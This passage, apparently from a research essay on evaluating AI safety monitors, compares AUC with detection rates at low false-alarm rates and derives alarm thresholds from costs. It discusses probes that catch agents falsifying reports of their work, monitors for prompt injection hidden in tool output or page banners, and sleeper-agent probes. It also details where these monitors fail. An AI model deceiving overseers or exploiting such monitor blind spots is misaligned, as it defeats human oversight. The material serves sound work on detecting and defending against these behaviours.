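*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 1% for a set of probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the two measures can be compared. Bajwa and Poesio chose the AUC as their main measure because no single threshold suited all their probes and because they agree with earlier work on probes that ranking is what matters in monitoring. They list the TPRs in an appendix.

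| Property and probe | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, difference of class means, averaged over tokens | 0.962 | 39.8% | 57% |
| High stakes, logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 68.4% | 62% |
| Sycophancy, logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.970 | 79.0% | 63% |
| Sycophancy, difference of class means, last token | 0.976 | 86.2% | 68% |

"High stakes" means that the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences, and "sycophancy" means agreeing with a user's false claim. The four AUCs are within 0.014 of one another, while the detection rates range from 40% to 86%. The two high-stakes probes are the best comparison, because Bajwa and Poesio tested them on the same examples. Their AUCs differ by 0.006, but their detection rates differ by 29 percentage points.

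These rates are imprecise. The high-stakes test had 500 negatives, so an FPR of 1% allows five false alarms, and the score of the fifth or sixth highest negative determines the TPR. The sycophancy test had 347 negatives, so it allows three. The AUC uses every pair of a positive and a negative and is much more stable, which is a fair reason to prefer it when data are scarce. But it can't provide information about the tail that the test set doesn't contain.

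All four results come from test examples built the same way as the training examples. When Bajwa and Poesio applied the high-stakes probes to real conversations, AUCs dropped to between 0.69 and 0.77, and no probe caught more than 7.3% of positives at an FPR of 1%. The probe with the highest AUC (0.774) caught 5.1%, while the one that caught 7.3% had an AUC of 0.755. An operator choosing by AUC would have picked the weaker alarm, though the choice hardly matters at rates this low.

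### Deceptive reports by agents

A clearer example comes from the AgentDecept benchmark, where Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for falsification, in which an agent makes an explicit false claim about what it did. The probe had an AUC of 0.979 on 37 positive and 295 negative trajectories from Gemini agents.

| FPR per neutral turn | Falsification probe | Three probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
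| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of positive trajectories. The combined detector, which raises an alarm if any of the probes for falsification, concealment or evasive wording does, had an AUC of 0.943. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 7 of 37 positive trajectories at the strictest threshold and all of them at the loosest. This probe would be very useful to an operator who can accept an FPR of 5% but of little use to one limited to 1%, although its AUC is the same for both.

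However, the two rates have different units. Zhang and colleagues measure the TPR per trajectory but set the FPR per neutral turn, where a turn is one step of an agent's run. If errors were independent, an FPR of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest trajectories with 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark.

The true figure must be lower if Zhang and colleagues computed the AUC over trajectories, as their counts suggest. With 37 positive and 295 honest trajectories, an AUC of 0.979 allows about 229 pairs in which the honest trajectory scored higher. At the 2% threshold the probe missed 16 positives, so each honest trajectory that raised an alarm accounts for 16 of those pairs. At most 14 honest trajectories, or about 5%, can have raised one. At the 1% threshold, with 30 misses, the limit is 7. The false alarms must therefore have clustered in a few trajectories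 instead of falling at random across turns.

On either unit, this probe did worse at strict thresholds than the normal model suggests. For this AUC, the model gives a TPR of 71% at an FPR of 1%, but the observed TPR was 19%. Chance variation among the 37 positives could explain little of this gap. But the threshold also depends on a small number of extreme turns, and a few honest turns with unusually high scores would be enough to raise it above the scores of most deceptive trajectories.

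### An audit of activation monitors

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether a high AUC leads to a useful alarm. Gao set thresholds on separate calibration data so that, with 95% confidence, the FPR would stay within a budget of 5% or 10%, then measured the FPR and TPR on test data. Before looking at these operating points, Gao decided that a monitor needed a TPR of at least 80% to count as useful.

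Two of the tests concern single requests. In one, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes inputs. In the other, it had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B had written anything, whether the model would refuse a request. Gao compared monitors that used only text features and other visible information against joint monitors that also used activations.

| Task and monitor | AUC | FPR and TPR, 5% budget | FPR and TPR, 10% budget |
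|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, visible information | 0.940 | 0.3%, 37.8% | 5.0%, 66.6% |
| High stakes, joint | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusal, visible information | 0.899 | 4.7%, 61.3% | 11.8%, 74.1% |
| Refusal, joint | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |

Neither joint monitor reached 80% at either budget. On high-stakes inputs, the one with an AUC of 0.957 missed more than a third of positives at the 5% budget. Part of the shortfall arose because Gao had limited data and had to choose a cautious threshold to be confident of staying under 5%. The FPR on the test data was only 0.7%. At that FPR, the normal model predicts a TPR of about 48% from the AUC, so the monitor's 64% was better than expected. The refusal monitor also beat the model's prediction at the 5% budget and roughly matched it at 10%. The curves for these two tasks therefore had no unusual shape, and the alarms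 were poor because an AUC of 0.94 or 0.96 is too low for a good alarm at an FPR of 1% or 2%.

The results also show that a small rise in AUC can accompany a large rise in TPR. On high-stakes inputs, adding activations raised the AUC by less than 0.02 but raised the TPR at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). Gao takes this as evidence that activation monitors can be worth having, and says the audit does not show that they fail in general. In the refusal task, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the joint monitor had an AUC of 0.943 and a TPR of 70.7% at the 5% budget, so the overlap does not explain the result.

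### AgentDojo and the unit of the AUC

The starkest figures in Gao's audit come from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns to an agent. The monitor used the activations of the agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model, just after it received this text to predict whether the agent would carry out the attacker's task. Gao let the agent attempt each case ten times. A monitor that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUC of 0.92 on single attempts. At the threshold for the 5% budget, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt succeeded for the attacker, and at the 10% budget it caught four.

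The AUC of 0.92 is computed over single attempts, while the TPR of zero is a share of cases, each with up to ten attempts. The threshold has to be high enough that even the highest-scoring safe attempt in a case rarely exceeds it. Gao warns against comparing the two figures and leaves this monitor out of a plot of AUC against detection, because including it would mix the two units. Gao reports an AUC over cases of 0.80 for another monitor, which read only the last token. At the 5% budget, that monitor caught 2 of 38 positive cases, with no false alarms in 75 negative cases.

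An AUC of 0.80 with a TPR of 5% is much less surprising. Under the normal model, such a detector would catch 13% of positives at an FPR of 1% and 3% at 0.1%. The monitor was poor at ranking cases as well as at raising alarms, but the AUC per attempt did not show this. The sample is also small, with only 38 positive cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 in advance and so labels the test as having insufficient support. With 38 cases, even a monitor with a true TPR of 9% could plausibly have caught none. At the 10% budget, the last-token monitor caught 20 of the 38, but its FPR on the test was 18.7%. A later section discusses this calibration failure.

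If an agent may retry a task, or if each step of a trajectory can raise an alarm, an AUC calculated on single attempts or steps doesn't measure how well the detector performs over the whole task or trajectory, which is what the operator needs to know. Developers who deploy agents can remove this source of error by calculating the AUC on the unit that triggers a review, but a high AUC can still go with poor detection at low FPRs.

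### A lower AUC with a better alarm

If the AUC depends mostly on thresholds that nobody uses, an alarm should be able to improve while its AUC falls. Gao found one such case in the refusal task. The usual training objective rewards a probe for separating the two classes at all thresholds, but Gao tried one that rewarded correct ranking only where the FPR was below 10%. The AUC of the activation monitor fell from 0.934 to 0.918. At the threshold for the 10% FPR budget, however, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing between the two versions by AUC would have rejected the one that worked better at that budget.

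The result shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but it is weak evidence for training probes this way. Gao had already seen the test results when making the change, and calls the finding exploratory. A separate version aimed at the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%, possibly because an objective limited to a narrow range of FPRs uses only the few highest-scoring negatives, which may differ between training and test data.

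### Alarms that come too late

A detector can also have a high AUC and a satisfactory TPR at a low FPR and still raise its alarm too late for anyone to act. De Negri and colleagues studied language models that fall into a loop and repeat themselves until they reach the response length limit. A probe that raised an alarm before the loop began would let the operator stop or redirect the response. The researchers noted where each loop started and set each probe's threshold so that only a small share of healthy responses triggered an alarm.

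They scored each response by its highest token score, as Zhang and colleagues did with trajectories, so the score does not depend on where in the response that token lies. A rule that fires only on the last token of a response that hits the length limit had an almost perfect AUC, because every looping response hits that limit and few healthy ones do. The rule cannot give a warning, because the response is over by the time it fires.

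The differences among real probes were less extreme but still large. On the model Apertus-8B, probes at every layer had an AUC above 0.96, but the best layer's probe flagged seven times as large a share of the 256 tokens before a loop as the worst layer's. De Negri and colleagues then ranked 27 probes by AUC on one set of responses, and compared this ranking with rankings by AUC and by share of tokens flagged before the loop on another set. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.79 between the two AUC rankings, so the differences in AUC were mostly real, but only 0.33 between the AUC ranking and the ranking by tokens flagged. Of two probes, the one with the higher AUC also flagged more tokens in advance about two-thirds of the time, barring ties, compared with half the time by chance.

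The classification task in their case is unusually easy, so the AUCs could differ only slightly. For a failure that is harder to recognise in a finished response, the AUC might be a better guide to early warning. But the same mismatch can arise in any system where an alarm is meant to interrupt a harmful action, because an AUC based on each trajectory's highest score counts an alarm raised after the harm the same as one raised before it.

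### Alarms for the wrong property

An AUC can also be high because the positives in a testbed differ from the negatives in some way other than the property of interest. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a probe to detect prompt injection in an agent that browses the web from screenshots. The attack was a banner of malicious instructions drawn on top of the page. The probe separated steps with the banner from steps without it at an AUC of 0.998.

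To find out what the probe had learned, Li and colleagues drew other banners in the same place, with the same size, font and colour. One kind contained gibberish with as many characters as the malicious text. The probe separated these gibberish banners from clean pages about as well as it had the malicious ones. In a direct comparison of malicious and gibberish banners, the 95% interval for the AUC included 0.5, so the probe may have been reacting to the presence of a banner. That comparison used only 20 banners of each kind, too few to show that the probe ignored their content altogether.

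They found a cruder version of the problem with attacks hidden in text. A simple classifier had an AUC of 1.000 using four numbers about each step, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. The probes on activations reached only 0.705 and 0.771. The researchers had made each positive by adding text to a clean prompt, so the added length alone was enough to identify the positives. This clue would not be available in ordinary use, where there is no clean version to compare with.

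If a probe responds to any banner, pages with advertisements or cookie notices will score as high as attacks, and the FPR in deployment will be much higher than in a test whose negatives had no banners. A stricter threshold does not solve this problem, because the error in choosing negatives affects the TPR at a fixed FPR as well as the AUC.

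## Other measures: fixed false-alarm rates, partial area and precision-recall

No measure can correct for a testbed with the wrong negatives. With sound test data, though, several measures describe the useful part of the ROC curve better than the AUC does. Detectors A and B are convenient for checking these measures because both have an AUC of 0.80, but A is the better alarm at low FPRs and B is better when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

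### TPR at a fixed FPR

The simplest alternative is to pick an FPR the operator could accept and report the TPR at that rate, which is the share of positives the alarm would catch. At an FPR of 0.1%, A catches 60% of positives and B catches 0.25%.

Researchers who study privacy attacks have adopted this measure. In a membership inference attack, someone guesses whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks of this kind. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same overall accuracy, but the first completely exposes some users, while the second is useless in practice.

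They found a similar problem in a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. Among the 1% of examples with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It identified no training examples at an FPR of 0.1%, and it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Its accuracy came from recognizing examples that were not in the training data.

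Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. *LeakBoost* (2026), a more recent attack paper, calls the focus on low FPRs a convention of the field and includes the AUC only as a supplement.

Logarithmic axes make the low FPRs visible. If the horizontal axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, FPRs below 1% take up three fifths of its width, compared with a hundredth on ordinary axes. The height of the curve above the diagonal then shows TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio of an alarm. B's curve runs parallel to the diagonal up to an FPR of 40% because its likelihood ratio is 2.5 throughout that range. A's curve is almost flat at 60%, so its likelihood ratio is 60 at an FPR of 1% and 600 at 0.1%.

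The same standard would suit papers on misalignment detectors, because it would make good detectors easier to compare. FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% would be a reasonable set. The best of Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes had an AUC of 99.3%, and one built from a question unrelated to danger reached 98.7%. Those AUCs differ by only 0.6 percentage points, but under the normal model they correspond to TPRs of 65% and 52% at an FPR of 0.1%.

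Part of the privacy argument doesn't carry over, because an overseer may lose a great deal by missing a misaligned model, whereas someone extracting training data loses little by missing an example. Low FPRs matter for monitoring traffic because reviewers can read only so many alarms, but that reason doesn't apply to a developer who audits a few models a year. A table of TPRs at FPRs up to 5% would make B look worthless to that developer. The FPR at a fixed TPR is a better measure for this developer, and B's is lower than A's at every TPR above 71%.

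### Partial area

A single point on the curve depends on a few high-scoring negatives. The partial AUC uses more of the data because it is the area under the curve between two FPRs, usually zero and some limit. With 500 negatives, the TPR at a 1% FPR depends on about the fifth-highest-scoring negative, while a partial AUC with a 10% limit uses the top 50. *LeakBoost* uses partial areas for this reason. Dividing the area by the width of the range, as *Quantitative maps of genetic interactions in yeast* does, gives the average TPR over that range.

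The range of FPRs is difficult to choose. The yeast study and *A boosting method for maximizing the partial area under the ROC curve* both stop at 10%, but nine tenths of that range lies above 1%. A detector that caught nothing below an FPR of 1% and everything above it would have an average TPR of 90% over that range, so the partial area could mislead an operator limited to 1% just as the full area could. The boosting paper points out that with a narrow enough range, the partial area is essentially the TPR at a fixed FPR.

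The choice can also change a study's conclusion. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* describes McClish's comparison of one reader's ROC curves for CT scans read with and without the patient's clinical history. The two curves differed significantly at an FPR of 10% but not over the range from 0 to 10%.

For A and B, the range decides everything.

| Range | Average over the range | A | B |
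|---|---|---|---|
| FPR from 0 to 1% | TPR | 60.2% | 1.3% |
| FPR from 0 to 10% | TPR | 62% | 12.5% |
| FPR from 0 to 50% | TPR | 70% | 60% |
| FPR from 0 to 100% (the AUC) | TPR | 80% | 80% |
| TPR from 90% to 100% | specificity | 12.5% | 62% |

A has the larger partial area over every FPR range that starts at zero and stops short of 100%, even though B has the higher TPR at every FPR between 29% and 100%. Widening the range therefore never helps a developer who needs to catch nearly every positive. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* describes the alternative in the last row, which limits the range by TPR instead. This version measures how many negatives the detector would leave unflagged if it had to catch at least 90% of positives, and B does far better on it.

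### Precision-recall curves and the argument about rare positives

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR) as the threshold varies. It shows how much an operator could trust the alarms at each level of recall. The area under the curve is the average precision across all levels of recall. If a detector's scores are unrelated to the labels, both its precision at every threshold and the area equal the base rate.

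Many papers claim that the precision-recall curve, or the area under it, is the better choice when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, illustrate this with a classifier that has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4. Its precision falls from 0.6 on ten positives and ten negatives to 0.33 on five positives and 15 negatives, while its point on the ROC plot stays the same. They argue that people misread high specificity on an ROC plot as a sign that the alarms are reliable.

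McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim as it applies to the area. They write both areas as averages over the positives. If the threshold t is set at the score of each positive in turn, then

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / alarm rate(t)],

where π is the base rate and the alarm rate is the share of all cases that the detector flags at t. The second formula follows from the first definition of precision, because (1 − π) × FPR / alarm rate is the share of alarms that are false.

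In the seven transcripts from the hand-drawn ROC curve, the positives scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the FPRs at those scores are 0, 1/4 and 1/4. Their average is 1/6, so the AUC is 0.83, as before. The alarm rates are 1/7, 3/7 and 4/7, which give precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/4 and a precision-recall area of 0.81. With 1,000 copies of each negative, the AUC stays at 0.83 but the precision-recall area falls to 0.33.

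Dividing by the alarm rate gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where few cases raise an alarm. Suppose six transcripts, from highest score to lowest, are positive, negative, positive, negative, positive, negative. The AUC is 6/9 and the precision-recall area is 0.76. Swapping the second and third transcripts corrects one mistake, as does swapping the fourth and fifth. Either swap alone raises the AUC to 7/9, but the swap nearer the top raises the precision-recall area to 0.87, while the other raises it only to 0.81.

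Half of those six transcripts are positive, so rare positives can't explain the difference. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on how much harm false alarms and misses each do. The precision-recall area suits cases where false alarms do a lot of harm and misses do little, such as choosing a few molecules for expensive drug trials. When misses do a lot of harm, as in early cancer screening, the most important mistakes are positives with low scores, and the precision-recall area gives these the least weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUC for such cases, and also when the harm from each error is unknown.

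A and B bear out the first part of this conclusion.

| Base rate | Area for a useless detector | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 2% (MODELS) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% (TRAFFIC) | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 0.00025 |

The precision-recall area favours A even on a balanced testbed. In MODELS it places B barely above a useless detector, although a developer who thinks a missed misaligned model is worse than 49 needless halts should choose B. The advice to use the AUC when misses are serious is less convincing. The AUC doesn't favour the wrong detector, but it scores the two equally, whereas the FPR at a fixed TPR identifies B as the better one.

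McDermott and colleagues also warn that optimizing precision-recall area can favor groups with higher base rates. They prove that if positives are rare enough in one group, and the scores in that group are calibrated, the correction that most improves the area will almost certainly lie entirely within the other group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the change that most improved the area made the ranking worse in the group with the 1% base rate. A developer who selects probes by precision-recall area might similarly get better at catching common jailbreaks while neglecting a rarer kind of attack.

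The claim about imbalance has spread widely despite its weak basis. In a search of over 1.5 million papers, McDermott and colleagues found 424 that made it. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The paper most often cited by mistake argued that the precision-recall curve can be more informative, but didn't say that its area is a better basis for choosing a model. The same distinction explains why Saito and Rehmsmeier's example survives the rebuttal, since an operator can learn something from precision that a point on the ROC plot doesn't show. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUC can mislead readers, but consider this separate from the question of which detector to prefer.

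### Precision at the deployment base rate

To predict precision in deployment, a reader has to adjust the testbed figure for the base rate, as with the calibrated trojan probabilities earlier:

odds in deployment = odds on the testbed × (deployment base-rate odds / testbed base-rate odds).

If 95% of a detector's alarms are correct on a balanced testbed, its precision falls to 28% in a deployment where 2% of cases are positive, because the odds that an alarm is correct fall from 19:1 to 19:49. At the base rate in TRAFFIC, precision would be about 0.2%. Both figures assume that the TPR and FPR are the same as on the testbed.

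No such conversion exists for the area under the precision-recall curve. Between a balanced testbed and TRAFFIC, A's area falls by less than a third while B's falls almost to zero, so finding the area at another base rate requires recalculating precision at every threshold. Readers can't do this if a paper reports only the area from its own testbed. Carlini and colleagues prefer the TPR and FPR partly because the share of members in the population is often unknown, and the share of misaligned models is even more uncertain.

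### Hand's objection and the H-measure

The previous section mentioned the objection that the AUC weights cost ratios differently for different detectors. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, derived it as follows. Let c be the cost of a false alarm as a fraction of the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. A cost ratio of 49 means c = 1/50, or 0.02. The expected loss per case is

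loss = c × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − c) × π × (1 − TPR).

For each value of c, the user minimises the loss by setting the threshold at the score where the probability of a positive equals c. Someone who doesn't know c can average these minimum losses over a range of plausible values. Hand showed that if the weights in this average come from the distribution of the detector's own scores, converted to calibrated probabilities, the result is 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC). Ranking detectors by AUC therefore means ranking them by average loss, but with different weights for each detector. Hand compared this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers without their units.

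In MODELS, the weights for A and B are almost entirely different. For A, 98.8% of the weight is on a cost ratio of 122.5 and the rest is on the case where only false alarms matter. For B, 41.2% is on a cost ratio of 19.6 and 58.8% is on the case where false alarms don't matter. Both averages are 0.00784, which is why the AUCs are equal, but no developer holds both sets of beliefs about costs.

Hand's remedy was the H-measure, which applies the same weights to every detector. If L is the detector's expected minimum loss and L₀ is the same quantity for a detector that cannot separate the classes at all, then H = 1 − L/L₀. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) explains that H is the fraction by which the detector reduces this loss. Ideally, researchers choose weights to fit the problem. For those who would rather not, Hand proposed a standard set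 that peaks where the two errors are equally serious. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later moved the peak to c = π, so that a miss counts for more when positives are rare, and kept the advice to report H under both the standard weights and the researcher's own.

| Weights on cost ratios, MODELS | H for A | H for B |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's original standard | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Revised standard | 0.59 | 0.04 |
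| All on a ratio of 10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| All on a ratio of 100 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The H-measure's revised standard weighting peaks at a ratio of 49, where A and B are equally good, but it still strongly favours A because the weight is widely spread. Only about 4% of it falls on ratios above 49, while about a quarter falls where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few people would accept that weighting when deciding whether to release a possibly misaligned model, so the H-measure is helpful here only if the developer supplies the costs.

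In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) make the same reply as in *Threshold Choice Methods*, that users may not set the best threshold, and add that the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. Here they set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and draw c separately, with all values equally likely. The expected loss again falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the assumptions are the same for every detector. They add that the H-measure is a variation on the area under the cost curve, an existing measure, and that Hand's standard weights are no less arbitrary than uniform ones.

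Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, conceded that this version of the AUC is coherent but called it inappropriate. If the threshold is set at a random case's score, the user is as likely to flag almost everyone as almost no one. When Flach and colleagues give the two classes equal weight, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.25 even for a detector that ranks every case correctly, all of it from badly placed thresholds, and 0.35 for a detector with an AUC of 0.80.

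A random threshold is a strange model of an operator who has a review budget, though Flach and colleagues are right that real thresholds are often poor. Hand and Anagnostopoulos say that if reviewers can examine only a fixed, known share of cases, the threshold is known too, and ordinary counts of correct and incorrect decisions are enough. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about comparisons made before anyone knows how the detector will be used.

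### What a detector paper should report

The two decision units need different figures because they differ in the number of test cases and in which error limits the operator.

| | Flagging an input or trajectory | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5% | FPR at TPRs of 80%, 90% and 100% |
| Curve | ROC on logarithmic axes | ROC on ordinary axes, with every model marked |
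| Precision | at several stated base rates, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | at several stated base rates, such as 0.2%, 2% and 10% |
| Data | numbers of positives and negatives, with FPRs for each kind of negative | the score and true label of every model |

For flagging, the TPR and FPR should both refer to the unit that triggers a review. The AgentDecept figures are hard to use because they give the TPR per trajectory and the FPR per turn. A paper should also leave out any FPR too low for its test set to measure reliably. With 1,000 negatives, an FPR of 0.1% is a single false alarm, so the 500 negatives in Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes test are too few for that row of the table. The AUC can stay as a secondary figure, since it is more stable and allows comparison with older work.

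When the decision is whether to stop a release, testbeds have too few models for partial areas or logarithmic plots. If a testbed has 20 misaligned models, each one moves the TPR by five percentage points, and "12 of 48 sound models" is more informative than "25%". A testbed without sound models, such as AuditBench, cannot supply the main figure. Publishing every model's score takes little effort when there are only a few dozen, and it lets developers calculate the loss at the cost ratio they believe is right. Taylor and colleagues published the blue team's stated confidence in each model in the sandbagging exercise, so readers can work out the hits and false alarms at any threshold.

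## Deriving a threshold from costs and the base rate

A developer who knows the base rate and can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can derive the threshold from these two numbers instead of picking it by eye. This section takes the costs of both errors as given.

### The probability at which to act

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Let C_FN be the cost of missing a positive and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Ignoring the case costs p × C_FN on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The alarm is the better choice when the second is no larger than the first, which rearranges to

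p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. A developer with that ratio should act even on a case that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

The threshold probability is 50% only when false alarms and misses have equal costs. Accuracy, the share of cases a detector gets right, implies equal costs because it counts every error the same. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

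Correct decisions can have costs too. Halting a release causes a delay even if the model is misaligned. Flores and colleagues therefore use a cost model in which every alarm costs C, right or wrong, and every miss costs L. The threshold probability is then C/L. This agrees with the first formula if C_FN is the extra cost of missing a positive rather than catching it, which is L − C. With C = 1 and L = 100, the cost ratio is 99 and the threshold is again 1%.

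In general, the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between the two decisions for a positive and for a negative. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset that assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower, 5 to lending to a bad one and 0 to either correct decision. Refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever applied, so the two costs of refusing should be equal. The mistake would distort the bank's accounts but leave its threshold unchanged, because the bank should refuse when the probability of default reaches one in six, whether the lost profit of 1 is recorded as a cost of refusing or a gain from lending.

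The stakes can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is at least 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%. A monitor for both petty scams and help with weapons could likewise apply two thresholds to one probe score.

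### From a probability to a slope

The rule needs a probability, and many detectors output only a score. Restating it in odds avoids the difficulty. The odds that a case is positive are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, so the developer should act when

likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN),

where π is the base rate. Call the right-hand side m. In TRAFFIC, with a cost ratio of 1,000, m is 9,999/1,000, or about 10, so the evidence must be ten times as probable for a positive as for a negative.

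In MODELS, with a cost ratio of 99, m is 49/99, or 0.49. Because m is below 1, the developer should halt a model even if the audit evidence slightly favours the model being sound. The 2% base rate of misalignment is already above the threshold probability of 1%, so the developer should halt models by default and use the audit to decide which ones to release.

The same number appears on the ROC plot. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per case at an operating point as

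π × (1 − TPR) × C_FN + (1 − π) × FPR × C_FP.

On an ROC plot, moving right adds false alarms and moving up removes misses. Two points have the same expected cost if the rise in TPR between them divided by the rise in FPR equals m. Points of equal cost therefore lie on a straight line with slope m, and parallel lines further up and to the left have lower costs. The best threshold is where the ROC curve meets the lowest-cost line that it reaches. On a smooth curve, the slope at that point is m. The slope is also the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at the threshold, so the plot and the algebra give the same answer.

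Provost and Fawcett's example has five negatives for every positive. If the two errors are equally serious, the cost lines have a slope of 5, and the best threshold is strict, near the left of the plot. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1/5 and the best threshold is much lower.

### Detectors A and B again

The curves of A and B have corners, and a cost line usually touches such a curve at a corner. For A, the useful corner is at an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 60%. For B, it is at an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 100%, although at slopes above 2.5 the best choice for B is never to raise an alarm. The table gives the expected cost per case, in units of the cost of one false alarm.

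| | MODELS, cost ratio 99 | TRAFFIC, cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the cost lines | 0.49 | 10 |
| A's best setting | no false alarms, catches 60% | no false alarms, catches 60% |
| A's expected cost | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| B's best setting | flags 40% of sound models, catches all | never raises an alarm |
| B's expected cost | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Among 1,000 models, A would release 8 misaligned ones, which at this cost ratio is as bad as 792 false halts. B would release no misaligned models but would halt 392 sound ones, so B is better here. The cost ratio in TRAFFIC is ten times higher, but A is better there because the ratio of negatives to positives is about 200 times higher.

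Plotting both detectors together shows where the preference changes. Provost and Fawcett draw the convex hull of the available operating points, which is like a string stretched tightly over them from above. A point below the hull is never the best choice, whatever the costs and base rate. For A and B, the hull runs from A's corner to B's along a line with a slope of 1, so the developer should use A when m is above 1 and B when it is below 1.

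The hull also shows whether uncertainty about the costs and base rate affects which classifier is best. Provost and Fawcett consider a case where a false alarm costs between $10 and $20 and a miss costs between $200 and $250, still with five negatives per positive. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and the same classifier is best throughout that range. Someone deciding on a release faces much wider ranges. The next table gives m for the three base rates of misaligned models considered earlier.

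| Cost ratio | 0.2% misaligned | 2% misaligned | 10% misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.009 |

A is better in the three cells above 1, and B is better in the other six. A developer who thinks a miss is at least 500 times as bad as a false halt should choose B at any of these base rates, without having to decide which one is right. If the ratio is near 100, the better choice depends on the base rate.

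The TRAFFIC detector from the first section had only two possible thresholds. The lower one catches 40 more positives and raises about 9,900 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the operator should use the lower threshold even though more than 99% of its alarms are false, so low precision alone is not a reason to raise a threshold.

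### Youden's J

People who don't want to state a cost ratio often use a default threshold. One popular default maximises Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR. J is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, and it is greatest where the curve's slope is 1, the same as the diagonal's.

Setting m = 1 in the formula gives a cost ratio of (1 − π)/π. Youden's J therefore has a built-in cost ratio that changes with the base rate, as Smits (2010) points out in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*. The index treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when half of the cases are positive, though Youden thought it did so in general. The implied ratio is 49 in MODELS and 9,999 in TRAFFIC. A doctor who uses J separately for men and women is judging a missed lung cancer differently in each group merely because the disease is more common in men. Smits finds it hard to believe that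 an oncologist would do this.

The effect on an alarm can be severe. Take a detector that follows the equal-variance normal model with an AUC of 0.95. The likelihood ratio of a score z standard deviations above the negatives' mean is exp(dz − d²/2), so the best threshold is at

z = d/2 + ln(m)/d.

Here d is 2.33. The table applies this to TRAFFIC with a cost ratio of 1,000.

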